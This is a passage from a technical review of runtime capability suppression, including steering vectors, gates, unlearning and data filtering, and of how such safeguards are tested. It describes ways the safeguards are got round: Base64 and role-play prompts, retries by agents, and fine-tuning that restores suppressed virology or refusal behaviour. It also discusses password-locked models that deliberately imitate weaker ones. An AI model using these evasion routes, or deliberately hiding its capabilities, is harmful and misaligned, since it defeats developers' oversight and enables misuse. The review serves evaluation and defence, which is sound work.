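For a harmless prompt x, p(x) is the original model's probability distribution over the next token, and p_v(x) is the distribution from the model being trained, with vector v applied. The KL divergence measures how much the two differ. Training varies the vector and its strength, and leaves some batches unsteered so that the model also behaves normally when steering is off. The weight updates go into a rank-128 adapter.

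Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that steering still had a strong effect on jailbreaks after this training, although the training could have made the model ignore steering altogether. They attribute this to the difference between jailbreaks and the ordinary questions used in training. Their best version reduced successful jailbreaks by 44% and lowered the MT-Bench score by only 1.5%. About 20% of these jailbreaks worked on the original model, so about 11% would still succeed. The researchers say they were not trying to bring failures close to zero.

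The smaller gate was a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. It worked poorly in early layers, so the researchers placed it at layer 20 of 32, the first tested layer where it recognised clearly more than 60% of MT-Bench prompts as safe. That is a low bar for a commercial product. The alternative, a separate classifier called Llama Guard 2, roughly doubled the total number of parameters.

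A developer could use KL-then-steer to protect related skills by training the model on microbiology questions while a virology vector is active. But the model might also learn to answer virology questions despite the vector, much as harmless biology text weakened the unlearning method CUT.

More recent methods reduce the harm by changing less of each activation. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) keeps a gate for each token and adds a check on every number in the activation. It leaves unchanged any number that barely differs between text with and without the unwanted content, and changes the others only when their current value fits the unwanted text better. For example, if a number averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with the same spread on both, GAPS changes it only when its value exceeds 1.

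At a fixed limit on capability loss, an existing gated method lowered Gemma-3-4B's share of toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding the checks lowered it to 0.48%. Getting a model to avoid a topic such as football or babies was harder. With CAST and the extra checks, the score for mentioning the topic was still 49% of its original level on Gemma and 61% on Qwen-3-1.7B. Avoiding a topic is also a behaviour, but it resembles suppressing knowledge of a subject more than avoiding toxic language does.

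### Results at a fixed strength

Even with a perfect gate, suppression fails if the intervention has too little effect on a particular request. In FaithSteer-BENCH, Ding and colleagues tested this for behaviours. They fixed each method's strength using separate calibration data, then applied three pass-or-fail tests. They call these tests "gates", but they judge a steering method and do not switch it on.

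- **Control:** The steered model gives the intended answer an average probability of at least 0.70, and at least 0.15 more than the unsteered model does. Its accuracy has to rise by at least 5 percentage points, and the result has to be stable across questions.
- **Utility:** Accuracy on general tests falls by no more than 2 percentage points.
- **Robustness:** The probability of the intended answer stays at 80% or more of its normal level under the most damaging change to the prompt. The changes include role-play, a different answer format and Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

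For refusal, Ding and colleagues report results for eight combinations of model and steering method. All eight failed the control test, and one passed the robustness test. The four that used difference-of-means vectors passed the utility test, while the four that used a direction taken from a trained classifier failed it, in one case lowering general accuracy by 11 points.

Steering raised the probability of the intended answer in all eight combinations counted as control failures. In six of them, the rise was less than 0.15. In the other two, both on Gemma-7B, the probability rose by 0.16 and 0.22 but stayed below 0.70. The verdicts therefore depend on thresholds that Ding and colleagues set by inspecting development results.

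The robustness failures are harder to interpret. Encoding the questions in Base64 did the most damage in every case, lowering the probability of the intended answer to between 0.46 and 0.51. Guessing between two options gives 0.5, so these small models may have been unable to read the encoded questions. The probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48 in the one combination that passed, and from 0.75 to 0.48 in one that failed. The first passed because steering had achieved less to begin with.

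Adding a role-play instruction to the prompt raised the probability of the intended answer from 0.75 to 0.86 when the target was refusal on Llama-2-13B, but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.67 when the target was hallucination on Llama-2-7B. A developer who tested only plain questions would not know whether the effect would grow or shrink in use.

An evaluator applying this kind of test to a capability should first check that the unsteered model can answer the altered question. If it can answer a virology question in Base64 or Chinese, the evaluator can then test whether suppression still works in that form. An unusual format might evade both the gate and the steering vector, which matters more for larger models because they are better at reading encoded text.

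### Variation across prompts and strengths

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They steered towards 150 behaviours, such as using emojis, asking a clarifying question or mentioning machine learning, on the same 50 prompts. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer showed the behaviour and still addressed the prompt coherently.

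Only 11–23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. This understates what a well-tuned vector can do, because the average includes strengths that were far too low or too high. As strength increased, success rose and then fell. The useful range of strengths varied greatly between concepts and less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the model from no visible effect to incoherent text. A developer who uses one strength for all virology questions could therefore leave some answers intact and make others unreadable.

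The outcome of steering can be partly predicted from the start of an answer. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier that compares steered and unsteered activations over the first six tokens and predicts whether the steering will be too weak, successful or too strong. On new concepts, it scored about 0.7 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A developer might use such a classifier to adjust the strength before the user sees an answer. For a capability, though, the training labels would have to record whether the answer is correct, which is harder to judge than whether it contains an emoji.

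Models also differ widely in how strongly they can be steered before their output becomes unusable. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, steered four models at the same strengths, using 100-pair sycophancy vectors scaled to length one. Mistral 7B produced almost nothing usable at a strength of 6 in either direction, and Llama 3.1 8B broke down at 20. Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5 Mini still produced usable text at 30, although many of Phi's answers ran into the length limit. The largest positive strength considered usable for each model at layer 20 made 90–100% of answers unusable when applied at any layer before 18.

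One likely reason is that activations have different typical lengths in different models and layers, so the same step can be small in one and very large in another. Some methods therefore set the strength relative to the length of each activation, but developers still have to recalibrate the strength for every new model.

The vectors were also much better at increasing sycophancy than at reducing it. Positive steering significantly increased one form of sycophancy on Phi and Mistral according to all three AI judges. Negative steering produced no significant reduction in 600 comparisons after correction for the number of tests. On Llama, some apparent reductions coincided with broken output and accuracy of only 3–15%, so the model was answering badly rather than resisting the user's mistaken beliefs. A vector that can strengthen a tendency may be unable to suppress it, and this could also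 apply to capabilities.

### Reasoning models and self-correction

A vector that works on one model may have little effect on a close relative trained to reason at length before answering. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, by Liu and Sreedhar, studied reasoning biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging its probability. These biases are tendencies to make certain errors, not capabilities. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was steered, the share of biased answers was 31% at α = 5 and 69% at α = −5, and no answers became incoherent. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but learned to reason from another model's outputs, the share varied by at most 5 percentage points and followed no steady trend.

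The reasoning model's activations still differed clearly between biased and unbiased cases. Its gate could therefore work even though its steering vector did not, and a developer who tested only the gate would be falsely reassured. Liu and Sreedhar limit their conclusion because they had not recalibrated the steering strength for the reasoning model. Usable strengths vary widely between models, so stronger steering might have worked, as might a different direction or steering at several layers.

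Models can also recover from steering partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began an explanation of probability by discussing body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question, although steering was still on. The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering.

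The rate of successful recovery is low, but a user can raise it by instructing the model to stop and get back on track after going off-topic. When McKenzie and colleagues added such an instruction, the rate on Llama-3.3-70B rose to 14.8%. They warn that such recovery could interfere with steering meant to improve safety. The repeated restarts resemble the reasoning failures in Anthropic's early prototypes, but nobody has shown that they have the same cause.

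Models may recover less often when suppression targets knowledge, because a plausible mistake about a virus is harder to notice than a mention of body positions in an explanation of probability. The experiment also can't establish whether larger models recover more often, because only one model recovered at a substantial rate, and it differed from the others in training as well as size. The experiment counted only recoveries that the model announced, so the true rate could be higher.

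### Long conversations

Steering can become more disruptive as a conversation continues. A model usually caches intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. If steering was on when the model processed those tokens, the cached results include its effects and influence every later token.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested how well steering holds over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They steered the model towards five concepts and measured the share of replies that were fluent and on-concept. With an ordinary difference-of-means vector, the share fell from 36% to 10% because the model began repeating itself. It fell from 93% to 80% with their own method, and from 91% to 71% with a written instruction.

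Their method removes incidental content from the vector by keeping only the part that lies along directions where activations vary more for the target concept than for other concepts. In a separate test, about 90% of the training examples came from one group of topics. The score fell by 46% for a vector without this step and by 12% for one made with their method. Removing incidental content may therefore help suppression last longer, but the test measured how well the model kept expressing a concept, not whether it stayed unable to do something.

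In a second study, ordinary steering held up better. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest or dismissive, and steered it back towards honesty or compassion, which are also behaviours. Adding the same vector to every token preserved coherence over 5 turns in the honesty test, but coherence declined over 10 turns in the compassion test. In both tests, the model repeated itself more than with two methods that steer only some tokens.

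One of those methods measures how far an activation h extends along the steering direction v̂, giving ρ = v̂ · h. If ρ is below a boundary m, it makes the change

h → h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

At α = 1, this method moves an activation below the boundary to the same distance above it. Activations above the boundary stay the same, and those just below it barely move. This method preserved general capabilities best. The other method moves every activation below the boundary to a fixed value, and damaged Llama's general capabilities when the target behavior was honesty. Many tokens in ordinary questions had activations near or below the boundary, so the method changed those activations even though the tokens had nothing to do with dishonesty. Checking every token creates many more opportunities for false positives.

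*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a graded gate that weakens steering on prompts unlike a reference set. The gate sets the strength at the last token of the prompt and keeps it for the whole answer, so if a dangerous subject first comes up halfway through a long answer, the gate cannot respond until the next request. CAST can switch on partway through an answer, but then stays on even if the model moves to a harmless subject.

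Switching steering off may not fully undo a false positive either, because the cache still holds results computed with the vector. The system would also have to recompute those results without it, and any bad answers would remain in the conversation. Nobody appears to have tested whether a suppressed capability returns or weakens further over many turns.

### Partial suppression in agentic tasks

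An average success rate can be misleading when people choose their requests to get around a safeguard. If suppression works on 95% of virology questions, a determined user will look for the other 5%. An agent may also find that 5% without trying to evade the safeguard, because it retries whatever fails.

The effect of retries depends on whether the agent can recognise a correct result. In a hypothetical ten-step task, the model normally completes each step 90% of the time, and suppression lowers this to 50%.

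| | Chance of finishing, one try per step | Chance of finishing, up to five tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 35% | almost 100% |
| Suppressed model | 0.1% | 73% |

With one try per step, suppression almost always prevents the agent from finishing. With five tries and a reliable way to check each result, the suppressed model finishes twice as often as the normal model does with one try. The calculation assumes that each try is independent, which favours the agent. If the vector blocks one essential fact, the model may make the same mistake every time, and more tries won't help unless it can get the fact from a reference source or another model.

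Partial suppression may be weakest where the model's answers can be checked quickly. An agent that writes software can run the code, read the error message and try again within seconds. Much of the language-model work that Anthropic targeted in Fable 5 can be checked in the same way, although a full training run is slow and expensive to repeat. Laboratory biology offers fewer quick checks, since an experiment may take days and fail for reasons unrelated to the model's advice. The same loss of accuracy on single questions could therefore be a serious obstacle in virology but only a delay in programming.

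## Recovery of suppressed capabilities by fine-tuning

Someone who can fine-tune a model may be able to undo suppression permanently, while a user who can only send requests has to get around it one answer at a time. Models trained to unlearn a capability usually regain most of it after a small amount of training on the subject, while models that never had it tend to take much longer to learn it. Researchers do not seem to have run the equivalent test on runtime suppression, with a steering vector or adapter left on while the model trains.

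### Who can fine-tune the model

Someone who uses a model through a chat window cannot fine-tune it, but they can rephrase a request, retry it or paste in information. Resistance to fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how well suppression works against them.

When a provider offers fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model and runs the result on its own computers. The provider therefore decides whether a steering vector or adapter is on during training, and can switch it on again afterwards. It can also compute a new steering vector from the fine-tuned model. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is an advantage over steering stored in the weights. But fine-tuning may change the activations that the vector or adapter acts on, in ways the provider cannot easily predict.

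Anyone who downloads or steals the base weights can run the model without the suppressor, so its protection against them is only as good as the developer's security for the weights.

A developer who wants to publish a model can merge a suppressing adapter into its weights, which leaves no separate component to remove. This doesn't help if the original weights are already public. Fine-tuning tests matter most for merged models and fine-tuning services.

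### Password-locked models

In 2024, researchers began testing whether fine-tuning could recover capabilities they knew a model had. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance returned. The main tests used models with about 7 billion parameters and covered programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU's general knowledge questions.

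Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the performance on tasks that call for long answers. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model can learn less from a one-letter answer than from a full solution. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics fully restored performance in the others. Recovery usually spread between subjects even when each had its own password, although those locks were weaker even before fine-tuning.

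The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Demonstrations from a weaker model raised performance above that model's level but often left it well short of the hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each answer, not demonstrations. It recovered most of the programming skill, provided the locked model sometimes solved a problem. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model almost never solved one.

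The locks may have been easy to undo because Greenblatt and colleagues added them to finished models by fine-tuning. To test this, they trained small models on an artificial task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount. The researchers also caution that their training made the hidden skill unusually prominent in the model, so a capability hidden in another way might be harder to recover.

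Fine-tuning can overwrite a password lock, which is part of the model's weights, but it cannot change a runtime suppressor such as a steering vector, which the provider applies again on every request. Fine-tuning would instead have to teach the model to perform well despite the vector.

### Whether unlearning removes facts

A model that answers a virology question correctly after training on virology may have recovered suppressed knowledge or just learned the fact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguished these possibilities by dividing the facts a model was meant to forget into two sets, then fine-tuning on the first and testing on the second. They chose facts that were as independent as possible; learning the year of one historical event, for example, is little help in dating another. Correct answers on the second set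 therefore had to come mostly from knowledge still in the weights.

One study tested whether fine-tuning could recover knowledge in Llama 3 8B after three kinds of unlearning, including RMU, using 628 questions for training and 157 for testing. For facts learned in the model's original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same fine-tuning. This figure isn't adjusted for guessing. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, 88% of that would be about 53%, or roughly 79% of the score above chance, which would still mean that most of the knowledge had survived.

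Results differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning before trying to remove them. After two of the three removal methods, little of this knowledge came back. Accuracy returned to less than 35% of the original, and guessing alone would give at least 25%. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on newly taught facts may overstate how robust a method is. The TOFU benchmark, which Turani and colleagues used for gated steering, consists of such facts.

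This approach can test whether a model has lost separate facts, but not whether it has lost a skill. Programming, for example, cannot be divided into two parts so that practice on one doesn't help with the other. The method could also miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different way, because uncovering one would not help uncover the others.

Dang and colleagues found that fine-tuning their unlearned models on a small number of samples related to the forgotten material fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated samples did not. They also found that attacks aimed at biology knowledge could restore cybersecurity knowledge. A provider that suppresses several subjects would therefore need to retest all of them after a customer fine-tunes the model, including those absent from the customer's data.

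### How to read a recovery curve

A recovery curve plots performance on the suppressed subject against the amount of fine-tuning on that subject. The curve nearly always rises, because training on a subject teaches it. The baseline is therefore the same fine-tuning applied to a model that has to learn the subject from scratch, usually because its developers filtered the subject out of its training data.

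Suppose an ordinary model scores 60% on virology questions, while a suppressed model and a filtered model both score 30%. After fine-tuning on a million tokens of virology, the suppressed model scores 58% and the filtered model 35%. The filtered model's gain suggests that new learning accounts for about 5 points, so most of the suppressed model's 28-point gain must have come from knowledge it already had. Similar gains in both models would have been consistent with the suppressed model having lost that knowledge, but wouldn't have proved it.

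*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearned models with a baseline trained only on the material that was not meant to be forgotten. It fine-tunes each model on a tenth of the forgotten material and measures how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can reproduce the rest. The baseline remained poor at reproducing the answers throughout. Models unlearned with RMU improved sharply under the usual method of updating weights, and less so under one that treats each weight matrix as a whole.

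Even very fast recovery is ambiguous without a comparison to a model that never had the capability. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that researchers had edited out of a small model returned after one to three training steps on the secret itself, depending on which part of the model they had edited. The paper concludes that the edit had not removed the secret. However, even the unedited model needed two steps by the same measure, and the paper gives no figure for a model that had never seen the secret, which might also have learned it within a few steps. A probe could still detect the secret in the edited model's activations, which is stronger evidence for the paper's conclusion.

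The paper includes an untrained model in a second test, which used background text that never mentioned the secret. Neither the untrained model nor the edited one came close to producing the secret in 50 steps. This test can't show whether the edited model still contained the secret, because the untrained model, which had no trace of it, gave the same result.

Deeb and Roger point out that a model that recovers slowly may still contain the knowledge, because some methods aim specifically to make fine-tuning slower. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tunes every model on the same 50 documents with the same settings, which allows a fair ranking of methods, but notes that a stronger attack would recover more from all of them. The ranking therefore doesn't show how much training a method would withstand.

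### Unlearning compared with filtering

The clearest comparison of data budgets comes from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which tested Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Like GRAM, SGTM confines knowledge of a subject to a small part of the model during training so that the developer can delete that part later. The researchers trained 254-million-parameter models on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology, measured by how well the models predicted biology articles.

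One experiment compared SGTM with RMU and two data filters. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Each model was then fine-tuned on text that was half biology until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model trained on all the data.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
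|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the original training data, or about 137 million tokens. The two models at the bottom of the table needed about two thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model had seen in training, as expected if they had to relearn most of the subject. The RMU model needed about a tenth, so most of its knowledge had probably remained in the weights.

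SGTM's small lead over the weak filter is less informative because the SGTM model was slightly worse at general text, and a weaker model may learn anything more slowly. Shilov and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match SGTM's performance on general text. Later in fine-tuning, SGTM's curve met that of the weakly filtered model.

Larger models show a similar gap between filtering and unlearning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters by filtering individual medical tokens, instead of whole documents, out of the training data. They report that filtering was ten times as robust to fine-tuning as the unlearning method RMU. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared GRAM with MaxEnt, another unlearning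 method.

In the largest of these experiments, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on that subject, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after training could withstand. One of those safeguards, Circuit Breaking, trains adapters that divert the model's activations on hazardous text. Its weakness suggests that merging a suppressing adapter into a published model may not protect it against fine-tuning.

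Circuit Breaking did have one advantage, in that it helped to prevent filtered models from using hazardous information in the prompt. A runtime suppressor might also help, because it can act on hazardous activations whether they come from the weights or the prompt. But none of the defences that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested, alone or combined, resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

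### Suppression during pretraining

A model can also be made harder to train on a subject than a model that never saw it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the most heavily medical documents out of the training data, up to a fifth of all tokens. They then used some of the removed documents as negative examples: after every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step to be worse at predicting them. DETER changes the permanent weights, so it is not runtime suppression, but it tests whether active suppression can add anything to filtering.

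Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned the finished models on PubMed, a collection of medical research articles. They counted the fine-tuning tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting such articles. The table gives these counts in millions.

| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
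| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, recovering the suppressed capability took about 20 times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with filtering alone. The RMU figures are not comparable with those of Shilov and colleagues, who applied RMU to a model that had learned the subject. The model here had not learned most of it, so RMU had much less knowledge to hide.

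Filtered models needed about 0.1 million tokens to catch up with unfiltered ones in Glarou and Jaggi's study, but at least 85 million in Shilov and colleagues' study. The difference is probably due to the choice of target text. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so it was probably not very good at predicting research articles, and a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how such articles are written. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of text, which removed that shortcut. Token budgets from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

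DETER's advantage also depends on what the test measures. At the largest model size, fine-tuning a DETER model to the target took nine times the budget needed for a token-filtered model. But when Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning well past the target and tested the models on medical questions, the DETER model scored level with the token-filtered one. It still scored lower than the model with ordinary filtering, so some of the extra resistance had lasted.

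The rise in a model's error after suppression is a poor guide to how long fine-tuning will take to recover the capability. Training software keeps running statistics about past updates, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate statistics for learning and for suppression. When the two shared statistics in a model with 113 million parameters, the error on medical articles (measured as loss) rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. Yet the model recovered slightly sooner, and almost all the extra error disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps. Sharing also raised the error on biology, an adjacent skill, by 25.60 instead of 0.57.

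The collateral damage was moderate with separate statistics. At the largest size, DETER raised the error by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology questions and 0.16 on general subjects. Filtering alone raised these errors by 1.27, 0.44 and 0.03, respectively.

Every model in the study eventually reached the target. The largest DETER model did so after 2.09 million tokens, only about 0.01% of the training data, so an attacker with a modest collection of medical articles would still have succeeded. The trend with size is less certain than the table suggests, because the researchers trained each model only once and used weaker suppression at the largest size.

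### Steering stored in the weights

All the experiments above concern knowledge or skills. The most direct test of whether steering survives fine-tuning concerns behaviours. Glass and colleagues stored steering permanently in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all the weights. For a direction r̂ of length one, they replaced each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

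W′ = W − a r̂ r̂ᵀW

At a = 1, this has the same effect as projecting r̂ out of all of the matrix's outputs, and smaller values remove only part of the r̂ component.

In one set of experiments, researchers used steering to suppress the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, which cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. They then trained the models on general questions and answers, of which they estimated about 0.1% of the answers were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, and steering lost 69% of its effect. The loss varied from 44% on one model to complete reversal on another.

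A second form of training, reinforcement learning on data that contained harmful prompts but no written refusals to copy, undid only 2% of the effect. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the training opposed the steering. They don't compare the two training methods directly, because the data and settings also differed.

Steering towards shorter answers lasted better. Ordinary fine-tuning undid 27% of the effect on average, with most of the loss in two models. The training data contained little that directly opposed brevity.

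The edit was still in place when the refusals came back. Fine-tuning restored on average about 1% of the matrices' original output along the refusal direction. Glass and colleagues infer that the models were refusing through a different mechanism, which they did not identify. A developer who checked only that the edit was still in the weights would wrongly conclude that it still worked.

It is less clear how much of this was recovery and how much was new learning. As a control, the researchers trained the original models on the same data, and the average refusal rate rose only from 90% to 94%. But most of those models already refused almost everything, so their rates could hardly rise. The exception was SOLAR-10.7B, which rose from 60% to 79%, so training on this data can make a model refuse more. A model that had never learned to refuse, like the baseline used for recovery curves, would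 be a more informative control.

If capabilities return in the same way, a customer could undo suppression by accident. For example, a laboratory might fine-tune a model on its own microbiology papers, a few of which discuss dangerous viruses. This could restore some of the suppressed virology, much as training on harmless biology text did after unlearning with CUT. Glass and colleagues advise providers to retest steered models after each round of fine-tuning.

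### Steering that stays on during fine-tuning

No published study appears to have tested whether a vector or adapter can keep a capability suppressed when customers use a fine-tuning service. Such a test would keep the vector or adapter on and unchanged while a customer's data changes the weights, and leave it on while researchers test the result. Several studies have left an intervention on during fine-tuning, but to control behaviours rather than suppress capabilities.

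Preventative steering applies a vector during training and switches it off afterwards. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers with an "evil" personality while steering it towards that personality. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training needed to change the weights less to produce it. The finished model scored about 92 out of 100 for evil without steering, and about 33 when it had been steered during training and the vector was then switched off. The method also hindered harmless learning. When all the training answers were in capital letters, it reduced the share of capitals in the model's own answers from 99% to 51%.

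The earlier *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023) does the same with a frozen adapter called a security vector. The adapter already produces the harmful behaviour during fine-tuning, so the base weights learn little from harmful examples. The developer then switches the adapter off. *Representation Noising* (2024) notes that this requires complete control over the fine-tuning process. Providers of fine-tuning services have that control, but publishers of open models do not.

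A suppressor would be active during training for the opposite reason, and might have the opposite effect. Grant and colleagues found that adding any steering vector during training can make the training push the model in the opposite direction. If a vector steers the model away from virology, fine-tuning might therefore push the weights towards it. The vector would then suppress virology less effectively, and the model might be better at virology than before fine-tuning if the vector were turned off. This is a conjecture, since their experiments concerned traits such as evil and sycophancy rather than capabilities.

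A provider could avoid that pressure by switching the suppressor off during training and back on afterwards. But the customer's data would then train the model at full strength, and the old vector might no longer suit the new activations, though a recomputed one might fit better. Glass and colleagues did not test whether steering along the original direction again would remove the refusals that had returned, but they suspect it would not.

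Two other results are more encouraging. In KL-then-steer, the steering vector still reduced jailbreaks after training, though the training didn't reward the model for resisting the vector on jailbreak prompts. *SaLoRA* (2025) adds a safety module intended to preserve a model's refusals while a user trains an adapter. After Llama-2-chat-7B was fine-tuned with this module, probes could still identify unsafe prompts from its activations about as well as before. This suggests that an activation-based gate could keep working after some fine-tuning, but the experiment didn't test whether a suppressed capability would stay suppressed.

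## How suppression should be evaluated

Runtime suppression is easier to test than most safeguards because a developer can switch it off. The developer can run the same model on the same questions with the suppressor off, with the gate triggering it as in deployment, and with it forced on for every request. Comparing the first two runs shows what users would lose. Forcing the suppressor on shows the effects of the intervention itself, which may be hard to see in the gated run if the gate rarely triggers it.

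The table sets out a test design based on these settings. Much of the case for this design comes from research on unlearning, which has similar measurement problems.

| What to test | Material | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Target capability | Multiple choice, written answers and multi-step tasks, with attempts to get around the suppressor | Off, gated and forced on |
| Adjacent skills | Questions at several distances from the target, plus a search for failures | Off, gated and forced on |
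| General ability | The developer's usual pre-release tests | Off and gated |
| Safety behaviour | Harmful requests on other subjects, with and without jailbreaks | Off and forced on |
| Reasoning | Long answers to problems with known solutions | Off and forced on |
| Recovery | Fine-tuning at several stated budgets | A model that never had the capability |

### Weaknesses of unlearning benchmarks

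An unlearning benchmark usually has a forget set of questions the model should no longer be able to answer and a retain set of questions it should still answer. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found this structure in 82% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024. They argue that it favours methods that only learn to tell the two sets apart. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also warns that results look too good when the sets have little in common.

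One of Thaker and colleagues' examples, ECO, closely resembles gated suppression. It uses a classifier to recognise forget questions, then corrupts the numerical form of the prompt before the model reads it. The classifier separated WMDP's hazardous questions from harmless ones perfectly because the test software put a line naming the subject above each question, and only the harmless subjects had "college" in their names. Without that line, its accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than guessing. Thaker and colleagues also trained a classifier on WMDP's collection of articles, and it did no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions. Developers should therefore test a gate on kinds of text it was not trained on.

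Real requests can also mix hazardous and harmless material. Thaker and colleagues put two questions about TOFU's invented authors into one prompt, one from the forget set and one from the retain set. A model that had never seen the forgotten author made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. An unlearned model refused both, while ECO answered both correctly. A gate that makes one decision per request could likewise block the harmless part or let the hazardous part through.

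In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) extended this test to four benchmarks. One method they tested was gradient ascent, which trains a model to become worse at predicting the text it is meant to forget. They measured how much of the original model's answer to a harmless question survived in the unlearned model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. On WMDP, the score was 0.23 when the harmless question stood alone and 0.06 when a hazardous question came with it. But they don't give the original model's score on the combined questions. Answering two questions at once may leave less room for each answer, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with unlearning. Running the combined questions with the suppressor off would show how much of the fall comes from combining them.

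A small change to a harmless question can also cause a failure. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong answer option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2". The accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell by 28%, while the original model's accuracy generally rose. When Hu and colleagues repeated the test with a longer list of terms, the RMU model's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, but the accuracy of a model unlearned with gradient ascent barely changed. Steering vectors and clamped features may have the same problem, because they also disturb activations.

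### Testing the target capability

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but a model can guess some of the answers without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed every WMDP biology question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of 1,273. They also made a version with 1,076 questions that scores each possible answer separately, so the model can't compare the options. The order of the options can affect scores too. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), moving the correct answers to a different position raised one method's unlearning score from 76.0 to 100. The score rose because the model favoured option A, which had often been the correct answer, and not because it had forgotten more.

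Whether a model appears to have lost a capability can depend on the answer format used to test it. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to the prompt. With this string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on WMDP biology when it only had to choose a letter, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. An evaluator would conclude from the first score that the knowledge was still there, but might conclude from the second that it was gone. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for every format. Written answers should carry more weight because they are closer to what a person seeking help would use, but a high score in any format is a warning that the model may still have the knowledge.

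Evaluators should also sample several answers to each question. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, criticises tests that check only the model's single most likely output. If a suppressed model gives the right answer 10% of the time, such a test may miss it, but someone who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once.

Target tests should also include attempts to get around the suppressor, in line with Siddiqui and colleagues' standard for capability control. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues put 16 solved examples in the prompt before each question. They also wrote 1,000 biology questions that a model could attempt either from memory or with the relevant paper's abstract provided. Comparing these two conditions is especially useful for runtime suppression, because it distinguishes a model that can't recall a fact from one that can't use it.

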